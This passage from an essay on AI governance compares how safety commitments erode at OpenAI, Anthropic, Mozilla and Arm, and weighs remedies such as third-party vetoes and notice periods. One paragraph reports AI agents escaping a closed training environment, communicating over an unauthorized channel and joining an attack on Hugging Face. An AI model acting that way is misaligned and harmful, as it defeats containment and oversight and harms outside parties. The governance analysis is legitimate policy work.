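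DeepMind is the closest AI comparison, since Google owns it outright. Microsoft does not own OpenAI, and OpenAI's nonprofit holds stock worth many billions of dollars instead of relying on yearly grants from a parent company. But the way the board changed is relevant to any developer with independent overseers, because a company can rewrite the rules on who may serve as a guardian of its mission without changing the mission's wording.

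### Mozilla's paymaster

Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, relies financially on Google, which does not own it but pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90 percent of the organization's revenue and that about 85 percent of that came from Google. Google therefore supplied roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue.

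Mozilla's mission includes protecting people's privacy online, and Google makes most of its money from advertising. Mozilla was no tougher on tracking when Google wasn't paying it, although we would expect it to be if dependence eroded that commitment. In 2013, Mozilla planned to block most third-party tracking cookies by default, but put it off. It made Yahoo the default search engine in the United States in 2014, and still hadn't taken that step when it returned to Google in 2017. It started blocking known trackers for all users in September 2019, when Google was paying again.

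Mozilla weakened one privacy promise in February 2025, when it removed a statement from its website saying that it had never sold users' personal data and never would. It explained that some laws define a "sale" very broadly. No known change in its deal with Google prompted the removal.

Mozilla's dependence on Google may show up elsewhere. Google is still the default search engine in Firefox, and blocking third-party cookies does little to stop it from learning what people search for there. Mozilla also opposed a ban on Google's payments in the US antitrust case over search, although the ban was meant to increase competition, which is another of Mozilla's aims. Muhlheim warned that losing the money could put Firefox out of business, and Mozilla argued that this would leave the web with fewer independent browsers. The argument may well be right, but we would also expect a dependent organization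 to make it. In September 2025, the judge let the payments continue but banned exclusive deals.

Google was paying for search traffic and could get it without asking Mozilla to change its privacy rules. The closest AI parallel is therefore a rule on testing models, which places little burden on a cloud company, rather than a cap on returns or a limit on licensing.

### A promise with a regulator behind it

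When the American food company Kraft was trying to buy the British chocolate maker Cadbury, it said it expected to keep a factory near Bristol open. It confirmed in February 2010, a week after winning control, that the factory would close. The Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, criticized Kraft publicly but could not reopen the factory. British rules later allowed a buyer to give the Panel formal undertakings, which the Panel can ask a court to enforce.

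SoftBank gave such undertakings in 2016, when it bought the British chip designer Arm for about £24 billion. It promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double its British workforce within five years. Arm belonged entirely to SoftBank and could not look for another partner, so it had as little bargaining power as Ben & Jerry's, but SoftBank kept the promises.

The Panel's powers probably help explain why SoftBank kept its undertakings, but SoftBank also wanted Arm to grow, so hiring engineers was less of a sacrifice. The deadline seems to have mattered. The undertakings ended in September 2021, and six months later, after a plan to sell Arm to Nvidia collapsed, Arm said it would cut 12 to 15 percent of its worldwide staff, mostly in Britain and the United States.

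Even a wholly owned company can therefore keep its protections, at least until they expire, if someone outside the deal can enforce them. AI safety promises would be harder to enforce this way because experts disagree about whether a model is safe, while anyone can check how many people a company employs or where its headquarters is. A model may also remain dangerous for much longer than five years.

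## Whether an outside enforcer keeps terms in place

SoftBank kept its promises about Arm as long as a regulator could take it to court over them. The nearest equivalent in AI is the list of conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set when they let OpenAI reorganize in October 2025. If terms last longer when an outside party can block or punish a change, these conditions should last longer than the return cap and the AGI clause did.

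### What the attorneys general changed

OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, was to turn its business into a typical public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit to give money away. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers, advocates and former OpenAI staff, notes that the nonprofit would have had no explicit connection to AI safety.

The public had a representative only because OpenAI was a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay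 in control.

Nonprofit control alone might have achieved little. Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation normally have to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, whoever elects them. The nonprofit could fire directors who put profit first, but their replacements would owe the same duties and might feel bound to make the same choice. The coalition wanted the company's charter to put the mission above everything else, but the final agreements put it first only on safety and security issues.

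The main terms are in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's conditions largely match them.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
| Model releases | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
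| Boards | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them; within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board |
| Resources | The company gives the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge |
| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff are available to meet California officials every quarter |
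| Notice | The nonprofit tells California at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker rights for its special shares, or a headquarters outside the state |

Disputes over the memorandum go to a state court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. California can hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review any change that requires notice. The memorandum gives nobody else a right to enforce it.

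Some of the terms are weaker than they first appear. California gets notice of a major change but cannot veto it, so it would have 21 days to persuade a court to step in. Several protections last only as long as the nonprofit holds the special shares that give it control, and its board may choose to give up those shares. Directors must ignore profit in decisions about "safety and security," but according to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the company's charter does not define that phrase.

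Whether the attorneys general prevented erosion depends on which earlier arrangement is the baseline. The nonprofit ended up much stronger than under the 2024 plan, but weaker than under the 2023 operating agreement, in which the mission took precedence over any duty to make a profit. The return cap still disappeared. The attorneys general therefore preserved part of what OpenAI had proposed to give up, which is good evidence that an outsider can change the result. Jennings called the talks "long and intensive". A developer weakening its structure only to satisfy a partner should have welcomed the attorneys general's help, so the length of the talks fits the shared-interest explanation better than dependence.

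### The first year

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 of the commitments in September. It rated five as compliant and presumed compliance with another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially noncompliant, and the other four were partly met, unclear or not yet due. Outsiders could therefore confirm full compliance with only a quarter of the commitments reviewed.

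The safety committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally requested delays to model releases, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. But it is not publicly known which models the committee delayed or why, or whether it did so before the agreement.

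A serious security failure in the summer of 2026 was a harder test. In May, models that OpenAI was training found a way to reach the internet from a training environment meant to be closed off. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages through an unauthorized channel, and around 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the coalition, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed one of OpenAI's servers, but the company fixed the problem and was running tests again by July 7.

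Decisions like these seem to be what the mission-only duty was meant to cover. But a bad decision doesn't prove that anyone put profit first, since staff may have misjudged the danger. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but hasn't said whether the committee knew about the earlier problems. California's attorney general is also investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement.

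The committee may also lack the means to find such problems itself. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, though it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

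On September 9, 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, to the nonprofit's board. He attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. His appointment gave the nonprofit a second director who is not also on the company's board, as the agreements required. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the "bare minimum" and suggests that OpenAI was responding to the uproar over Hugging Face.

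The complaint about timing is weak, because OpenAI met the deadline with seven weeks to spare. It could also have met the requirement by appointing someone who knew nothing about AI safety. The critics have a stronger case about the board as a whole, since nine of its 11 members still sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. If the two disagreed, those nine would be on both sides and could outvote the other two members. Two of the nine joined in July, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

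OpenAI does not seem to have answered the report card directly. After the Hugging Face attack, it promised new safeguards, slowed some of its training and said it would update its safety framework. It also asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. The governance scholar Ellen Aprill thinks the agreements protect the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the company has to disclose so little.

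OpenAI is not known to have weakened any of the conditions so far, whereas Anthropic loosened parts of its own scaling policy several times in three years. But OpenAI's conditions have been tested for only one year, and the company has not yet listed its shares. The nonprofit's special shares will matter more once outside investors can see what the nonprofit's control costs them.

### Musk's lawsuit came too late

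Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original commitments, asking the court to unwind the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

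The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date the deadline passed was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

Deadlines for filing suit work poorly for promises that weaken in steps. If a term loses a tenth of its remaining force every year, a donor who sues after the first year can show little harm. After six years nearly half the protection has gone, but a court may decide that the donor should have sued in the first year. California law gives the state's attorney general more time, allowing ten years to bring a charitable trust claim.

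Musk was also an unusual plaintiff because he had given OpenAI millions of dollars, could pay for years of litigation and ran a competing AI company. An ordinary member of the public would have had no right to sue. But the case forced OpenAI and Microsoft to reveal emails and contract terms that no regulator had published, so private lawsuits can expose erosion even when they fail to reverse it.

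### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general has a similar role there. It relies instead on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust holds a special Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the authorized board, or four of the seven directors. The share has no expiration date and no claim on profits.

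*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against releasing it or replace directors, but they could not stop the release themselves.

The trust also has to fill its seats to keep its majority. A director it had elected resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant in early October, when loops (2026) described the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust's directors then held three of the six occupied seats, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trust still had the power to restore its majority at any time but had not used it.

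Anthropic's seven founders hold the other special share, Class F, through a jointly owned company. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, including the election of the other three directors, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic's stated reason for the change, in a draft filing quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

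The founders' control does not depend on how much stock they own. Figures in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) imply that they together held about 10 percent of the company. If they gave away 80 percent of that, as they have pledged to, they would keep about 2 percent of the stock and still have 50.1 percent of the votes.

Public shareholders own Class A stock and share the remaining 49.9 percent of the votes with the founders, who also own some Class A stock. According to the prospectus, public shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote. The exceptions are that the founders' special share follows the Class A vote if most of the founders can't agree, and disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. Public shareholders can also sell their stock, or sue if the company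 misleads them. Under Delaware law, a group with $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over whether its directors balanced their duties properly. But according to Not For Private Gain, as of May 2025 there was no known reported case in which shareholders had enforced such a company's public purpose.

How the trust itself could change is less clear. Before the share offering, Anthropic's charter let the company convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several shareholder classes agreed. The trust agreement was not public, but loops inferred that it must contain any way of dissolving the trust without its consent. After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. Employees have Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters.

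This is a real obstacle for an outside investor who wants to remove the trust, but a much weaker check on Anthropic's founders and staff, because they are among those who would gain most if the company relaxed a safety rule to raise its share price. The founders may well be more committed to the mission than any likely successor, but the public then depends on their judgment rather than on an enforcer.

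The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has more power than Anthropic's trust but less distance from the business.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | All of the company's directors | Four of seven |
| Power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | None directly |
| Financial stake | About 26 percent of the company, held separately from its special shares | None |
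| Independence | Nine of 11 directors also sit on the company's board | Trustees have no financial stake |
| Public enforcer | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | None with a comparable role |
| How its control could end | Its own board could give up the special shares | Founders and employees could together overrule it, in Mowshowitz's reading |

Bracy points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still choose the company's directors. Selling would reduce its interest in a high share price and might make it a tougher overseer.

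Anthropic's Class N shares, which are different from OpenAI's special shares of the same name, carry no ordinary votes and are held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google. These partners therefore can't vote to remove a safeguard. They could still ask for a concession when Anthropic needs more computing power, which no share structure prevents.

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

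California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state enforce AI developers' published safety frameworks. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. An earlier version of the New York bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not.

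SB 53 still allows a company to weaken its framework. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the company decide how much risk is too much. If the company makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public may learn of the change only after it has taken effect. Under the memorandum, by contrast, California gets notice before certain changes at OpenAI.

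The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of what is in their own frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to comply and calls for developers to send their frameworks and later updates to the EU's AI Office. A company that weakened its framework too far could break the law even if it fully followed the new version. It is unclear how strictly the European Commission will enforce the Act, since it could not fine these developers until August 2026.

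The EU can impose much larger fines than SB 53 allows. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, a $1 million fine under SB 53 would equal about eight minutes of revenue and would matter mainly because of the publicity. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a company earning at that rate all year.

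Even a small penalty can discourage a company from putting ambitious promises in the document the penalty applies to. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the EU code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's main safety framework, which remains in effect. The main framework calls for halting further development if a model reaches a critical level of danger, and for testing by outside groups. The legal version omits the halt and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. It also applies largely to models OpenAI has released, while the main framework covers internal use too.

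Anthropic had already done something similar. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy. Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a company that risks a fine whenever it misses a target will set easier targets, and a second document lets it keep the harder ones public. But the law then enforces only the easier targets, and the company can drop the others whenever it likes.

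These laws therefore do more to stop companies from breaking their promises than from rewriting them. A pledge like OpenAI's 20 percent of computing power would be much riskier to ignore if it were in a legally binding framework, but that risk also gives a company a reason to leave it out. To prevent this, a law could set its own minimum standards, or require companies to give notice and get an outside review before they loosen a framework.

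It is unclear whether the developers want such constraints. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53, and Amodei says Anthropic argued for a tougher version than the one that passed. Both positions fit the competition explanation, because a law also binds rivals. But Anthropic also shared with Congress a draft federal bill that, according to Mowshowitz, would have overridden much state law. A uniform national rule could be better for everyone, but if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced, it would remove an enforcer.

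### Designing terms that last

No single design deals with every cause of erosion, and each has a cost.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party veto | The signatories agree to drop a term that protects other people | Slower decisions, and an overseer who may be poorly informed or have other aims |
| Delay and public notice | A term disappears quietly or during a cash shortage | A badly designed rule stays in force for longer |
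| Automatic trigger | Nobody acts when a company breaks its promise | False alarms, and disputes over definitions |
| Several sources of funding | One partner uses its leverage | More investors to satisfy, who may all want the same change |
| Promise conditional on rivals | A careful developer falls behind | Rivals' conduct is hard to verify, so the promise may never take effect |

When both signatories gain at the public's expense, the most direct remedy is to give a third party a veto. OpenAI's charitable status gave two attorneys general leverage over it, but most developers would have to create an equivalent by contract or accept one by law. A government agency with the veto would answer to the public, but it may also buy the models, as the Pentagon does. A private body can be more independent, but it needs its own staff and secure funding. The veto should also cover changes to the rules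 on who can serve as an overseer, since new term limits helped empty the old board at Ben & Jerry's.

A compulsory delay makes selling a safeguard less useful in an emergency. Suppose a partner would pay 20 once a developer had removed a term, and removal takes six rounds of bargaining. If the developer discounts payments by a factor of 0.8 per round, the payment is worth about 5 today (20 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 5.2). A developer that values the term at 10 would sell it for an immediate payment of 20, but not for the delayed one. The partner could offer to pay in advance, but it would risk losing the money if public objections stopped the change.

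The delay need not apply when a company makes its rules stricter. But many revisions tighten one part of a rule and loosen another, so someone has to decide whether each revision counts as stricter. A rule could also turn out to be dangerous, for example if it stopped staff from fixing a security flaw. An outside reviewer could approve urgent exceptions, as long as the developer's lack of money did not count as an emergency.

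Automatic triggers take effect without anyone having to complain or sue. For example, a developer could deposit money with a third party, who would give it to a safety charity if the developer released a model without a required outside test. This works well for a fact that is easy to check, such as whether the test took place, but less well for a judgment about danger. Suppose 5 percent of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 safe ones. A strict trigger would stop about two safe models for every dangerous one, and the developer would have a reasonable case for loosening it. An automatic rule can also work against the public, as the yearly increase in Microsoft's return cap did.

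Having more funders helps preserve a safety term only if the developer wants to keep it and at least one funder can provide enough money and does not object to the term. Nonvoting shares can limit investors' formal power, but the developer may get a lower price for them.

A promise that depends on what rivals do needs someone who can see inside several companies and announce when the condition is met. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could help do this if they measured the same things at each company. Rivals that agree to slow down together may also face questions under competition law, so governments might need to approve the agreement.

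A notice period is probably the easiest of these designs to adopt, because it does not require anyone to agree on how dangerous a model is. But if a company puts the notice period in a policy it can rewrite at any time, it can delete the notice period before changing the other terms. The rule would have to be in something the company cannot change alone, such as a law or an agreement with an attorney general.
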